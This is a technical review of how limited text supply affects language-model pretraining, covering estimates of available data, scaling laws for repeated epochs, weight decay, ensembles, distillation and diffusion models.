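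The degree of overtraining at the leading labs is therefore important, but they don't publish it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) estimate that labs use up to 100 times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. At 100 times that ratio, a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations would need about 400 trillion tokens, more than the central estimate of the stock. Beam has about 1,000 tokens per active parameter but only 47 per total parameter, so its ratio is either 50 times the compute-optimal one or a little over twice it, depending on which parameters are counted.

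A developer that runs out of text by overtraining can still train a larger model on the same text, even one with more than 15 trillion parameters. Villalobos and colleagues used the Chinchilla loss formula to project the effect of growing models while training data stays at 300 trillion tokens. The gains eventually levelled off, but only after an improvement equivalent to using up to 100 times more compute. Because the formula leaves out overfitting, it gives a minimum loss for that amount of data but no maximum useful model size.

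### Text and data from outside the public web

The largest reserve of text is private. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens. Using all of it would delay running out of text by only about a year and a half, and they doubt that developers will be able to. Training on private messages would seriously violate privacy, competing companies control the platforms, and the writing is probably worse than ordinary web text.

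One estimate puts the web's images at 300 trillion tokens and its video at 1,350 trillion, counting about 30 tokens for each image or second of video. At that rate, the video would last about 1.4 million years. If someone talked throughout at 150 words a minute, the transcripts would contain about 140 trillion tokens. Much video has no speech, so the actual transcripts must add far less.

Code and books are even smaller sources of text. Beam's training set has 3.6 trillion unique tokens of code and web pages about code, about a quarter of its unique text. AI companies have been buying used books in bulk, and 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* (2026) reports single orders of 1,000 to a million copies. At 100,000 words each, a million different books would contain about 125 billion tokens, less than 1% of Beam's unique text, though they may still be worth buying for their quality.

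Companies also cannot simply pay people to write more. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and earn hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Companies instead buy small amounts of specialized data. Snorkel AI, which sells expert-designed training sets, reached a valuation of more than $3.5 billion in 2026, triple its valuation a year earlier. 姚 describes Snorkel's work with a New York cancer centre on a model that classifies patients by tumour type. Specialists wrote eight rules for labelling medical records and refined them against 3,200 records that experts had labelled by hand. The finished model was 93% accurate. Such data can be used to train a model in a particular skill, but there is far too little of it to support a larger network.

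### Languages with little text

Text can run out in one language long before it does overall. Chinese accounts for 1.3% of web content and English for 49%, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026). If that share held for the indexed web, its 510 trillion tokens would include under seven trillion in Chinese before filtering. Much of what people write in Chinese is on WeChat and Douyin, which don't share data with outside developers, and publishers have begun to prohibit AI training on their work. In June 2026, China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build national training sets by 2028 for fields such as manufacturing, health care and finance. Investors expect publishers to profit, and 东方财富网's *AI语料短缺瓶颈凸显 数据基建新机遇有望释放* (2026) reports a rise in the shares of Chinese companies with text to sell.

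The shortage of Chinese text has not stopped Chinese companies from building some of the largest disclosed training sets, because they can use text in other languages. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on text in 119 languages. The shortage presumably weakens a model's command of Chinese and its knowledge of subjects that people write about mainly in Chinese.

Nepali is a more extreme case. *Arkios* (2026), which describes a model with about a billion parameters, could gather only 4.2 billion unique tokens of public Nepali text, enough for a compute-optimal model of about 200 million parameters. The paper expects that a larger model would improve much more in English than in Nepali, but it does not test this by training one.

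### Predictions of a "data wall"

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues predicted that developers would use up all high-quality text by 2024. They were wrong mainly because they underestimated the supply. They assumed that about half of a good training set must come from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later research showed that carefully filtered web text could do better, which raised their estimate of the stock fivefold. Accounting for repeated training on the same text raised it by another two to five times.

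The revised forecast attracted wide attention in June 2024. PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data* (2024) warned that systems like ChatGPT could soon run out of the writing that keeps making them smarter. That December, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said at the NeurIPS conference that the field had reached "peak data" and that pretraining, the main stage of training on text, would end in its current form. Both forecasts allowed for continued progress in AI. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to find other sources of data or ways to need less, and Sutskever suggested several possible successors to pretraining, including synthetic data.

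AI models have kept improving. An Epoch AI analysis from September 2026 found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best and ahead of the earlier trend.

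A shortage of text has not halted AI so far, but rising capability scores are poor evidence that text was plentiful, because scores can rise without more of it. Much of the recent improvement came after pretraining, from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. This takes tasks and compute rather than more human writing. For Beam, Reflection generated over 100 million attempts in four weeks, and the model's results were still improving with added compute when the run stopped. Its stock of pretraining text did not grow during that time.

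A shortage could still slow pretraining itself. Patel and Han trained small models on different combinations of the public training methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better models by a factor of 3.7. Much of the improvement in data came from collecting more of the web and filtering it better, and neither can go on indefinitely if the web hardly grows. But their largest runs used only 10^19 operations, and they think data quality may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well.

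## Training larger models on repeated text

At 20 tokens per parameter, one epoch on a trillion tokens suits a model with 50 billion parameters. If repeated tokens were as useful as new ones, four epochs on the same text would suit a model with 200 billion. But repeated tokens are less useful, and after enough epochs they make the model worse. How soon this happens depends partly on the model's size, so experiments with repetition can help to find the useful size. Most of these experiments used ordinary training recipes with weak regularization or none, and stronger weight decay would change several of the results.

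### Four epochs are nearly as good as new text

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2025, first released in 2023). In one set of runs, they kept the model and the total number of tokens fixed and varied only how many tokens were unique. When a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 178 billion tokens, its loss was only 0.5% higher with 44 billion unique tokens repeated for four epochs than with entirely new text. A smaller model's scores on 19 language tasks also held up until about four epochs. In runs with 44 epochs, the loss began to rise partway through training.

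To describe the decline, Muennighoff and colleagues assumed that each pass teaches the model a constant fraction of what it has left to learn from the text. Each repetition is then worth slightly less than the one before. If R is the number of epochs and U the number of unique tokens, the effective amount of data is

$$D' = U\left[1 + R_D^{*}\left(1 - e^{-(R-1)/R_D^{*}}\right)\right], \qquad R_D^{*} \approx 15.4$$

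By this formula, training for four epochs is equivalent to training once on 3.7 times as much unique text. Training for 16 epochs is equivalent to 10.6 times as much, and 40 epochs to 15.2 times. The multiple never exceeds 16.4, however many epochs are used.

They treated extra parameters the same way. Let N_U be the compute-optimal size for a single epoch on the text. The effective size of a larger model, with N parameters, is

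$$N' = N_U\left[1 + R_N^{*}\left(1 - e^{-(N/N_U-1)/R_N^{*}}\right)\right], \qquad R_N^{*} \approx 5.3$$

N′ can never exceed 6.3 times N_U. The predicted loss comes from putting D′ and N′ in place of D and N in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula.

Under these formulas, extra epochs and parameters can stop helping but can never increase the loss. When real models were trained on 100 million unique tokens, however, the loss was lowest with 146 million parameters and 59 epochs, and it rose when either number was much higher. Even in a single epoch on that text, models with more than two billion parameters did worse than models with 200 million to one billion.

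Muennighoff and colleagues left most runs of this kind out of the fit. They reasoned that a developer can always stop training sooner or choose a smaller model, and that better regularization would probably turn the harm into a plateau. That is sensible for planning a training run, but it means the formula has no size beyond which adding parameters hurts. The rise in loss is also sometimes temporary. Several small models got worse at around 200 epochs and then improved again with many more, a pattern called double descent.

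### Adding a penalty for overfitting

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, let the loss rise. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to one billion parameters on 50 million to six billion unique tokens, for up to 16 epochs. Their formula counts every repeated token as fully useful, then adds a separate penalty for overfitting:

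$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(RU)^{\beta}} + P\,(R-1)\,\frac{N}{U}$$

The penalty grows with the number of extra epochs and the number of parameters per unique token. With ordinary weight decay, P was about 0.023, so each extra epoch adds about 0.023 to the loss of a model with one parameter per unique token, and about 0.23 to the loss of a model ten times larger.

With this one added constant, the formula accounts for 95% of the variation in loss among the repeated runs, compared with 58% for the formula with effective data and effective parameters. It also does better on Muennighoff and colleagues' own runs, at 94% compared with 87%. A version with four fitted constants accounts for 99% of the variation in the newer runs, and its penalty grows faster than the number of extra epochs.

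The two teams give opposite advice on how to use more compute when the text is fixed. Muennighoff and colleagues recommend increasing epochs slightly faster than parameters, while Lovelace and colleagues recommend training larger models for fewer epochs past a certain budget. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the constants in the older study's basic loss formula, which came from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs and explained only 71% of the variation among the older study's own single-epoch runs. When they refitted those constants, R*_N rose from 5.3 to about 3,300, so extra parameters no longer lost value. The rapid decline in the original fit had mostly compensated for the poor fit of the old constants.

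They also tested the advice by training the model that each formula recommended. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, the model from their own formula had 2.2 billion parameters and reached a loss of 2.88 after three epochs. The model from the older formula had 950 million parameters and reached 2.96 after seven epochs. But in an earlier comparison on 25 billion unique tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues found that the smaller model did slightly better. It had 6.3 billion parameters and reached a loss of 2.359 after 9.7 epochs, while a model with 8.7 billion parameters reached 2.376 after 7.1 epochs. More tests support the newer advice, but they all used much less text than Muennighoff's comparison.

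### What a repeated token is worth

Both teams inferred the value of repetition from a formula fitted to many runs. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured it more directly. Chai and Xiong trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters on 5 to 300 tokens per parameter, for 1 to 16 epochs, without weight decay. At each size they also trained models for one epoch on different amounts of new text, which showed how much new text it takes to reach a given loss.

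For a repeated run, they looked up the amount of new text, U_eq, that would have given the same loss. The average value of a repeated token is then

$$\eta = \frac{U_{eq} - U}{D - U}$$

In one example, a model trained for two epochs on 25 billion tokens did as well as it would have with 46.2 billion unique tokens. The second epoch was worth 21.2 billion new tokens out of 25 billion, so η was 0.85.

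A second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as new text at every training length. The value of further epochs depended on how many tokens the model processed per parameter. Over eight epochs, repeated tokens had an average value of zero or less at 5 tokens per parameter, but about 0.65 at 300. Chai and Xiong define the critical epoch count, R_c, as the number of epochs at which the average value falls to one half:

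$$R_c \approx 2.7\left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{0.24}$$

They measured this at four to five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. It hardly changed with model size.

They also measured the cost of repetition by comparing each repeated run with a model of the same size that had processed equally many new tokens. The excess loss follows a simple rule:

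$$\Delta L = 0.0203\,z^{1.07}, \qquad z = (R-1)\,\frac{N}{U}$$

Here N includes the embedding parameters, and loss is measured in bits per byte of text. A difference of 0.01 bits per byte is roughly 0.03 in the usual loss per token. Lovelace and colleagues' penalty also uses z, so z has now worked in two quite different training setups.

The rule shows why four epochs seem harmless and 16 do not. If a model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, four epochs means five unique tokens per parameter, so z is 3/5 and the excess loss is about 0.012. With 16 epochs, there are only 1.25 unique tokens per parameter, so z is 12 and the excess loss is 0.29, about 25 times as much.

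Repetition also sometimes made models worse. Of the 80 repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single epoch on the same text, 21 ended with a higher loss. A formula based on effective data cannot represent this, because the value it gives repeated text is never negative.

### Why studies disagreed about larger models

Some earlier work found that larger models suffer more from repetition, and some found no such problem. Because z depends on the number of parameters per unique token, the answer changes with what the researchers hold fixed. Chai and Xiong ran all three versions of the experiment:

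| Held fixed | Model sizes | Effect of a larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Unique text, at one billion tokens | 127 million to 2 billion | Best number of epochs falls from 15 to under 4 |
| Unique tokens per parameter, at 2.5 | 23 million to 1.2 billion | Best number of epochs stays near 4 on web text |
| Total tokens per parameter, at 20, half from a subset seen eight times | 45 million to 1.2 billion | Cost of repetition falls by a third on web text |

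A larger model needs fewer epochs than a smaller one trained on the same text. If the amount of text grows with the model, the best number of epochs barely changes.

Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, found the same trend with fixed text. They trained models on 100 million tokens from one source at a time, with general web text making up a fifth of the training. On Wikipedia text, the best number of passes tested was 48 for a model with 35 million parameters and 24 for one with 80 million. On a collection of mathematical text, a model with 520 million parameters did better with eight passes than with 16 in all twelve pairs of runs, and the eight-pass runs used half the compute.

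Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters and concluded that repeated tokens lose value as the number of tokens per parameter rises. Chai and Xiong found the opposite, and the disagreement is unresolved. Qin and colleagues extrapolate that the four-epoch rule holds only for models of around three billion parameters near the compute-optimal ratio, and that larger models, or models with more text, should be trained for fewer epochs.

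Chai and Xiong suspect that the difference in results comes from the method. Qin and colleagues inferred the value of repeated tokens from a fitted formula, and where the loss curve is nearly flat, a small error in the fit becomes a large error in the inferred value. When Chai and Xiong tried this approach on their own runs, the trend with tokens per parameter disappeared. The direct measurements therefore seem more trustworthy. But Qin and colleagues also tuned the weight decay, while Chai and Xiong used none, so the method may not fully explain the difference.

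### Whether larger datasets can be repeated more

In *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied repetition in linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs and is simple enough to analyse exactly. They asked how many times larger a dataset of new examples would need to be to match R epochs on U examples.

In the first case, the number of weights is fixed and the answers contain random noise. When the number of epochs, R, is small, the error comes mainly from imperfect training and shrinks in proportion to log(RU)/(RU), where U is the number of distinct examples. When R is large, the remaining error comes from which examples happen to be in the dataset. It shrinks in proportion to 1/U, and repetition doesn't reduce it. At one epoch the first error is larger than the second by a factor that grows with log U, so repetition can remove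 a larger share of the error when the dataset is larger. Extra epochs help almost as much as new examples while R is well below log U, and hardly at all once R is well above it.

Text more closely resembles their second case, in which some features are common and others very rare, as with words. In that case, the number of useful epochs grows as a power of U rather than as its logarithm.

Yan and colleagues then trained a language model with 0.3 billion parameters on 0.2 to 2 billion unique tokens. They recorded the number of epochs at which the whole run was worth only 75% as much as training on the same number of new tokens. This was about 0.80 log U + 5.21, where U is the number of unique tokens in billions. If the logarithm is natural, this gives about four epochs for the smallest dataset and six for the largest. For Qwen3's training set of 36 trillion tokens, it would give about 14,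 but that set is 18,000 times the size of the largest they tested.

There are two reasons to doubt that number. First, the model stayed the same size, so more text also meant more tokens per parameter. Chai and Xiong's results suggest that much of the extra tolerance would disappear if the model grew along with the text. Second, the logarithm in the theorem depends on a constant learning rate, whereas developers normally lower the rate during training. Yan and colleagues show that with a suitably declining rate, the gain from repetition in their first case has a fixed ceiling, however large the dataset.

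### How the text is repeated

When a model sees repeated text can greatly affect its final loss, even if the model, unique text and number of epochs stay the same. Chai and Xiong compared going through the whole text once per epoch with training on each portion several times in a row before moving to the next. Repeating portions in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, when typical losses were around 1. Shuffling the order of the portions within each epoch changed the loss by less than 0.01.

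The gap between a model's loss on its training text and its loss on new text can be a misleading sign of overfitting. Researchers often treat a large gap as a warning, but in the consecutive runs the gap nearly disappeared while the loss on new text got worse.

Developers often repeat only part of their text, sometimes by accident, because large collections contain duplicates. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) is the best-known study of this problem. According to Muennighoff and colleagues, its main result was that repeating just 0.1% of the data 100 times made a model significantly worse. The paper also links the harm to damage in the parts of the network that help it generalize.

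*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) reports that, when the share of compute spent on repeated text is constant, repeating a subset of the training data an intermediate number of times does the most damage. A large subset seen a few times does less harm, as does a tiny one seen very often, probably because a model barely memorizes the large subset and needs few of its parameters to memorize the tiny one. The most damaging number of repetitions rises with model size.

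Repeating scarce text does less harm when it is mixed with plenty of new text. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, trained models more than 2,000 times on mixtures of a scarce kind of text, such as German, and an unlimited kind, such as English. The best number of passes through the scarce text was as high as 15 to 20. Larger models began to overfit the scarce text sooner, but they reached a lower loss on it before overfitting began. In one comparison, the largest model had 539 million parameters, and its training data included only 100 million unique German tokens.

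The effect of repetition also depends on the kind of text. In Chai and Xiong's runs with a small model, 16 epochs on code raised the loss 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while the loss on books did not rise. They also tried splitting the text into different tokens in each epoch. This made the results slightly worse with four epochs or fewer but lowered the loss by 0.154 with 16, presumably because the changing tokens made the text harder to memorize.

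### Estimating the useful size

Chai and Xiong combined their rule for excess loss with a formula fitted to the single-epoch runs to predict the loss for many combinations of model size and epochs. For 0.5 billion unique tokens, the predicted loss is lowest at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. For one billion, it is lowest at 297 million parameters and 5.6 epochs. Within the range they studied, adding parameters or epochs beyond these values would use more compute and raise the predicted loss.

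These sizes amount to 0.33 and 0.30 parameters per unique token. Training for one epoch at 20 tokens per parameter would give only 0.05, so repetition makes the best model about six times as large.

Reflection's Beam is an example of a frontier-sized collection, with 13.7 trillion unique tokens. At 0.30 parameters per token, the best model for it would have about four trillion parameters. But the predicted size grew by a factor of only 1.8 when the text doubled, and if that trend continued, the best model would have about one trillion. Both figures rest on two predictions about small models. Beam has almost 14,000 times as much text as the larger of the two datasets, and a model with four trillion parameters would be 11,000 times the size of the largest one in the runs used for the fit.

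There is a more serious problem with using these figures as the useful size. The calculation covers only models with up to 361 million parameters that process at least five tokens per parameter. Chai and Xiong's own measurements suggest that larger models would do better. For 0.5 billion unique tokens, the lowest loss they measured, after small adjustments for the amount of text, came from the largest model in the set. In separate runs on one billion unique tokens, the best loss at each size kept falling all the way to the largest model, which had two billion parameters:

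| Parameters | Best number of epochs tested | Loss, in bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| 127 million | 16 | 1.015 |
| 252 million | 8 | 0.999 |
| 511 million | 8 | 0.993 |
| 1 billion | 4 | 0.979 |
| 2 billion | 4 | 0.964 |

The useful size for that text is therefore at least two billion parameters, or two per unique token. This is nearly seven times the size the fitted formula gives. The two-billion-parameter model processed only about two tokens per parameter, which is outside the formula's range.

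Lovelace and colleagues' tests with ordinary weight decay come closer to finding the actual turning point, because they include models that were too large:

| Unique tokens | Parameters | Parameters per unique token | Epochs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 350 million | 1.4 | 6 | 3.15 |
| 250 million | 700 million | 2.8 | 5 | 3.13 |
| 250 million | 3 billion | 12 | 2 | 3.14 |
| 500 million | 700 million | 1.4 | 5 | 2.92 |
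| 500 million | 2.2 billion | 4.4 | 3 | 2.88 |
| 500 million | 5 billion | 10 | 2 | 2.90 |

The best models had 2.8 and 4.4 parameters per unique token. The losses differ so little that the turning point could be somewhat higher or lower, and the two largest models might have done better with a different number of epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues' best model for 100 million tokens had about 1.5 parameters per token.

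A reasonable estimate of the useful size under ordinary training is therefore one to five parameters per unique token, or 20 to 100 times what the 20-to-1 rule gives for a single epoch. If the same range held for Beam's text, the useful size would be roughly 14 to 70 trillion parameters. Training even the smallest model in that range for four epochs would take about 5 × 10^27 operations, around ten times the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, so compute would limit the model's size before text did.

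Nobody has tested the range at anything near that scale. The nearest case among the models in these studies is Galactica, a scientific language model from 2022 with 120 billion parameters and 106 billion unique tokens, or about 1.1 parameters per unique token. It kept improving over four epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues calculated that a model a third of the size, trained for three times as long, would have been better, but they didn't train one. Their calculation also relied on the discount for extra parameters that Lovelace and colleagues later found to be mistaken.

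The gains from approaching the useful size are also small. In Chai and Xiong's runs on one billion tokens, going from 252 million to two billion parameters lowered the loss by only 3.5%. Doubling the unique text for the 252-million-parameter model would probably have lowered it about as much, since quadrupling the text to four billion tokens and training for eight epochs lowered the loss by 6%.

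## Regularization and ensembles when data is fixed

The experiments with repeated text put the useful size at one to five parameters per unique token, but most used ordinary weight decay or none, so they could not show whether a better training method would have made use of the extra parameters. Kim and colleagues tested this by fixing the amount of text, without limiting compute, and tuning the training separately for each network size. With enough weight decay, adding parameters did not hurt performance at any size they tested.

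### Tuning weight decay for each size

They trained models with 150, 300, 600 and 1,400 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. Their "standard recipe" kept weight decay at 0.1, a default that developers have copied from GPT-3. Even with the best learning rate and number of epochs for each size, the 1,400-million-parameter model did worse than the 600-million one. The best loss at any size was 3.75. The useful size was therefore below seven parameters per unique token, which agrees with the earlier studies.

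Kim and colleagues then tuned weight decay as well, and kept searching until no change to any one of the three settings improved the result:

| Parameters | Best epochs at weight decay 0.1 | Best epochs with tuned weight decay | Tuned weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 8 | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 8 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 4 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 4 | 8 | 3.2 |

The two larger models needed 32 times the usual weight decay. At a learning rate of 0.001, that shrinks every parameter by 0.32% at each step, compared with 0.01% at the usual setting.

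With these settings, every increase in size lowered the loss. The results fit a simple curve, with N in billions of parameters:

$$L(N) = 3.43 + \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}$$

The fitted curve levels off at a loss of 3.43, and each doubling of model size roughly halves the gap between the loss and that floor. On this curve, the gap is 0.17 at 300 million parameters and less than 0.04 at 1.4 billion, so a still larger model would gain very little. The estimated floor changed by at most 0.02 when Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with different random starts, but it comes from fitting three constants to only four points.

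They also ran the standard recipe on up to 1.6 billion tokens to see how much text it would need to match these results. The tuned 1.4-billion-parameter model did as well as the standard recipe would have done with 2.09 times as much text. Matching the floor would take 2.29 times as much.

The steady improvement depended on careful tuning. A developer who reuses a small model's best weight decay for a large model could still see the loss rise, and might wrongly blame the data.

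### Why an oversized model needs more regularization

The explanation comes from regression theory. Suppose a program predicts a number by giving a weight to each of N measurements, and learns the weights from U noisy examples. If N is much smaller than U, no set of weights can match the noise in every example, and the noise mostly averages out. When N equals U, exactly one set of weights usually fits every example perfectly, including the noise. Some of those weights tend to be huge, and their effects cancel on the training examples but not on new ones. When N is much larger than U, many sets of weights fit perfectly, and ordinary training tends to find one with small weights, so predictions improve again.

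As N grows, the error on new examples can fall, rise to a peak near N = U, and then fall again. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this pattern, called double descent, in some small models as they added epochs.

Weight decay works against the peak. The measurements vary together in certain patterns, and the training examples cover some of these patterns much better than others. If s is how strongly the examples vary along one pattern, fitting the weights multiplies the noise along that pattern by

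$$\frac{s}{s^2+\lambda}$$

where λ is the strength of the weight decay. Without weight decay, this is simply 1/s. For a pattern that the examples barely cover, with s = 0.01, the fit magnifies the noise 100 times. Setting λ to 0.01 cuts that to about 1. For a well-covered pattern, with s = 1, the same weight decay only changes the multiplier from 1 to 0.99. It therefore suppresses the patterns that the examples reveal too little about and leaves the others almost untouched. Barely covered patterns are a particular problem when N is close to U, which is why the error peaks there.

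Kim and colleagues cite theoretical work predicting that if the regularization strength λ is set to its best value at each model size N, the error falls steadily as N grows, even where it would otherwise have peaked. The theory covers regression rather than language models, so it makes their result less surprising but doesn't guarantee that the result holds for larger models.

### Several models instead of one

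An ensemble is a group of models that make each prediction together. Kim and colleagues trained several models of the same size on the same text, varying only the random starting parameters and the order of the text. They averaged the scores the models gave to each possible next token. An ensemble of K models takes K times as much compute to train and run as one of its members, so they compared each ensemble with a single model that had the same total number of parameters.

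Ensembles did better than single models. As Kim and colleagues added 300-million-parameter models to an ensemble, its loss approached 3.34, and the remaining gap shrank roughly in proportion to 1/K, where K is the number of models. By the fitted curves, two such models reach a loss of about 3.46, while one model with 600 million parameters reaches 3.51. Three models, with 900 million parameters in total, had a loss below 3.43, the estimated minimum for a single model of any size.

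Averaging models helps partly because some of each model's errors come from the randomness of its own training run, and averaging cancels these out. Kim and colleagues also point to a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li. A passage often contains several clues that each make the next word predictable. A model that has learned one of them already predicts its training text well, so further training does little to teach it the others. Models with different random starts tend to learn different clues, and the ensemble can use them all. A single larger model has room for every clue but still tends to stop after learning one.

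The best settings for an ensemble fit this account. Each model should train for more epochs and with less weight decay than would be best for a model used alone. Each then overfits slightly in its own way, and their average is better. These settings lowered the estimated floor from 3.34 to 3.27.

The individual models can be too small. An ensemble of 150-million-parameter models has a floor above 3.43, however many it contains. Kim and colleagues therefore estimated what would happen if both the number of models and the size of each grew without limit:

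| Method, with 200 million tokens | Loss |
|---|---|
| Standard recipe, best size | 3.75 |
| Tuned weight decay, one model of unlimited size | 3.43 |
| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 |
| The same, with settings tuned for ensembles | 3.27 |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 |

To match the last figure, the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text. This is the least certain result in the paper, because it is a limit estimated from other estimated limits. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues actually trained had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, and it performed as well as the standard recipe does when given 3.75 times as much text.

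They chose their methods by loss and only then looked at benchmark scores. On three sets of simple science and common-sense questions, their best ensemble beat the best model from the standard recipe by 9% on average. They also tried ensembles on an existing three-billion-parameter Llama model, which they trained further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. One copy averaged 35.8% on three mathematics benchmarks, while an ensemble of eight copies trained with different random seeds averaged 40.6%. One copy trained on the full collection of 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%, but that run used older settings, so the comparison somewhat favors the ensemble. Changing only the batch size, the amount of text processed per step, had raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%. Extra weight decay did not help in this experiment.

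### Distilling an ensemble into a small model

Running eight models for every prediction takes a lot of computation. Distillation avoids this by training a new model, the student, to imitate a better one, the teacher. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained a single 300-million-parameter student on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The ensemble's loss was 3.32 and the student's was 3.36, while the best ordinary model of that size reached 3.57. The student kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the ordinary model, with an eighth of the computation per prediction.

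The small network, which was trained differently, also reached a loss below 3.43, the limit that tuned weight decay had given for single models of unlimited size. That limit therefore applied to only one way of using the 200 million tokens, which could support a lower loss.

Even an ordinary 300-million-parameter teacher helped. A student of the same size, trained on the original text plus the teacher's output, reached a loss of about 3.43. This is surprising, since the teacher had learned only from the original text. Allen-Zhu and Li explain that the student learns the clues the teacher found and, because it has a different random start, some others as well, so it works like an ensemble of two models inside one network.

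### The NanoGPT Slowrun

Q Labs, an AI research group, runs an open challenge to reach the lowest loss by training on 100 million tokens of web text with unlimited compute. In March 2026, Q Labs announced in *NanoGPT Slowrun* that an ensemble of models with 1.8 billion parameters each, 18 billion in total, had matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens. Each model in the ensemble had 18 parameters per unique token, 360 times the compute-optimal ratio.

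Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) describe a similar ensemble in *q0*, Q Labs' June paper. Its eight models were each trained for 32 epochs with a weight decay of 1.3, and its loss was 3.048. They then found a way to build an ensemble with less training, using one long run instead of training every model from scratch. During the run, they repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate, and saved a copy of the model every two epochs, when the rate was lowest. After the first few copies, they also trained each new one to match the previous copy's predictions. Finally, they used a small set of held-out text to decide how much weight each copy should get. The new ensemble matched the eight-model one after about 56 epochs in total instead of 256, and at 256 epochs its loss was 3.003.

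The gains were shrinking by then. Nearly four times as much training, 960 epochs in total, lowered the loss only to 2.987. Mandal and colleagues estimate that this is 12.9 times as data-efficient as a standard model.

The tenfold and 12.9-fold figures depend heavily on the standard model, which performed poorly on small amounts of text. Its loss was 4.73 on 100 million tokens. Q Labs' own model reached 3.80 after one ordinary pass over the same amount of text, which is already a 2.3-fold gain in efficiency. Four ordinary passes lowered its loss to 3.365, a fourfold gain. Much of the tenfold saving therefore came from a better basic model and a few repetitions, before any ensemble was used. Kim and colleagues' 3.75-fold figure is lower partly because their baseline already repeated its text the best number of times.

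### Diffusion models and masked text

Another approach changes what the model has to predict. A **diffusion language model** trains on passages with a random share of the tokens hidden, and it predicts the hidden tokens from those on both sides instead of only the earlier ones. Each epoch hides different tokens, so a repeated passage gives the model a different prediction task. To generate text, the model starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several steps.

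Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 diffusion models and 100 ordinary (autoregressive) models on 25 to 100 million unique tokens, for up to 800 epochs. On 100 million tokens, the best ordinary model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs, and longer training made it worse. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 epochs and was still improving. Repeated text was almost as useful as new text for about 100 epochs in diffusion models, compared with four in ordinary models. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, reported that their diffusion model learned as much from 0.5 billion unique tokens as an ordinary model did from about 1.5 billion.

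Prabhudesai and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1 for both kinds of model, and this turned out to matter a great deal. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the comparison on 100 million tokens with models of 257 million parameters:

| Model | Loss at weight decay 0.1 | Loss with strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

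Strong weight decay helped both models, but it helped the ordinary model more, so the diffusion model lost its lead. The loss reported for a diffusion model is only an upper limit on its true loss, so the 0.06 difference on the right doesn't show that ordinary models are better. The two were also about equal at 140 million and 664 million parameters.

Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, reached a similar conclusion using benchmark scores. They trained 0.6-billion-parameter models for 120 epochs on three billion tokens. The diffusion model averaged 48.1% on six benchmarks and the ordinary model 46.8%. Raising the ordinary model's weight decay to 0.5 raised its average to 50.0%. Dropout, which switches off a random tenth of certain signals inside the network at each step, raised it to 51.3%. Hiding random input tokens from the ordinary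 model gave 48.0%, almost the same as the diffusion model's score, so Gao and colleagues concluded that diffusion models resist overfitting because tokens are hidden during training.

This conflicts with some of the earlier evidence. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that hiding tokens from ordinary models did not improve loss. They got closer to diffusion's result by training an ordinary model to predict text in 16 different orders. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* also reports that adding noise to ordinary models helps but does not close the gap with diffusion. Differences in the strength and kind of regularization may explain the disagreement. Xu and colleagues' test is the most informative because they applied strong weight decay to both kinds of model.

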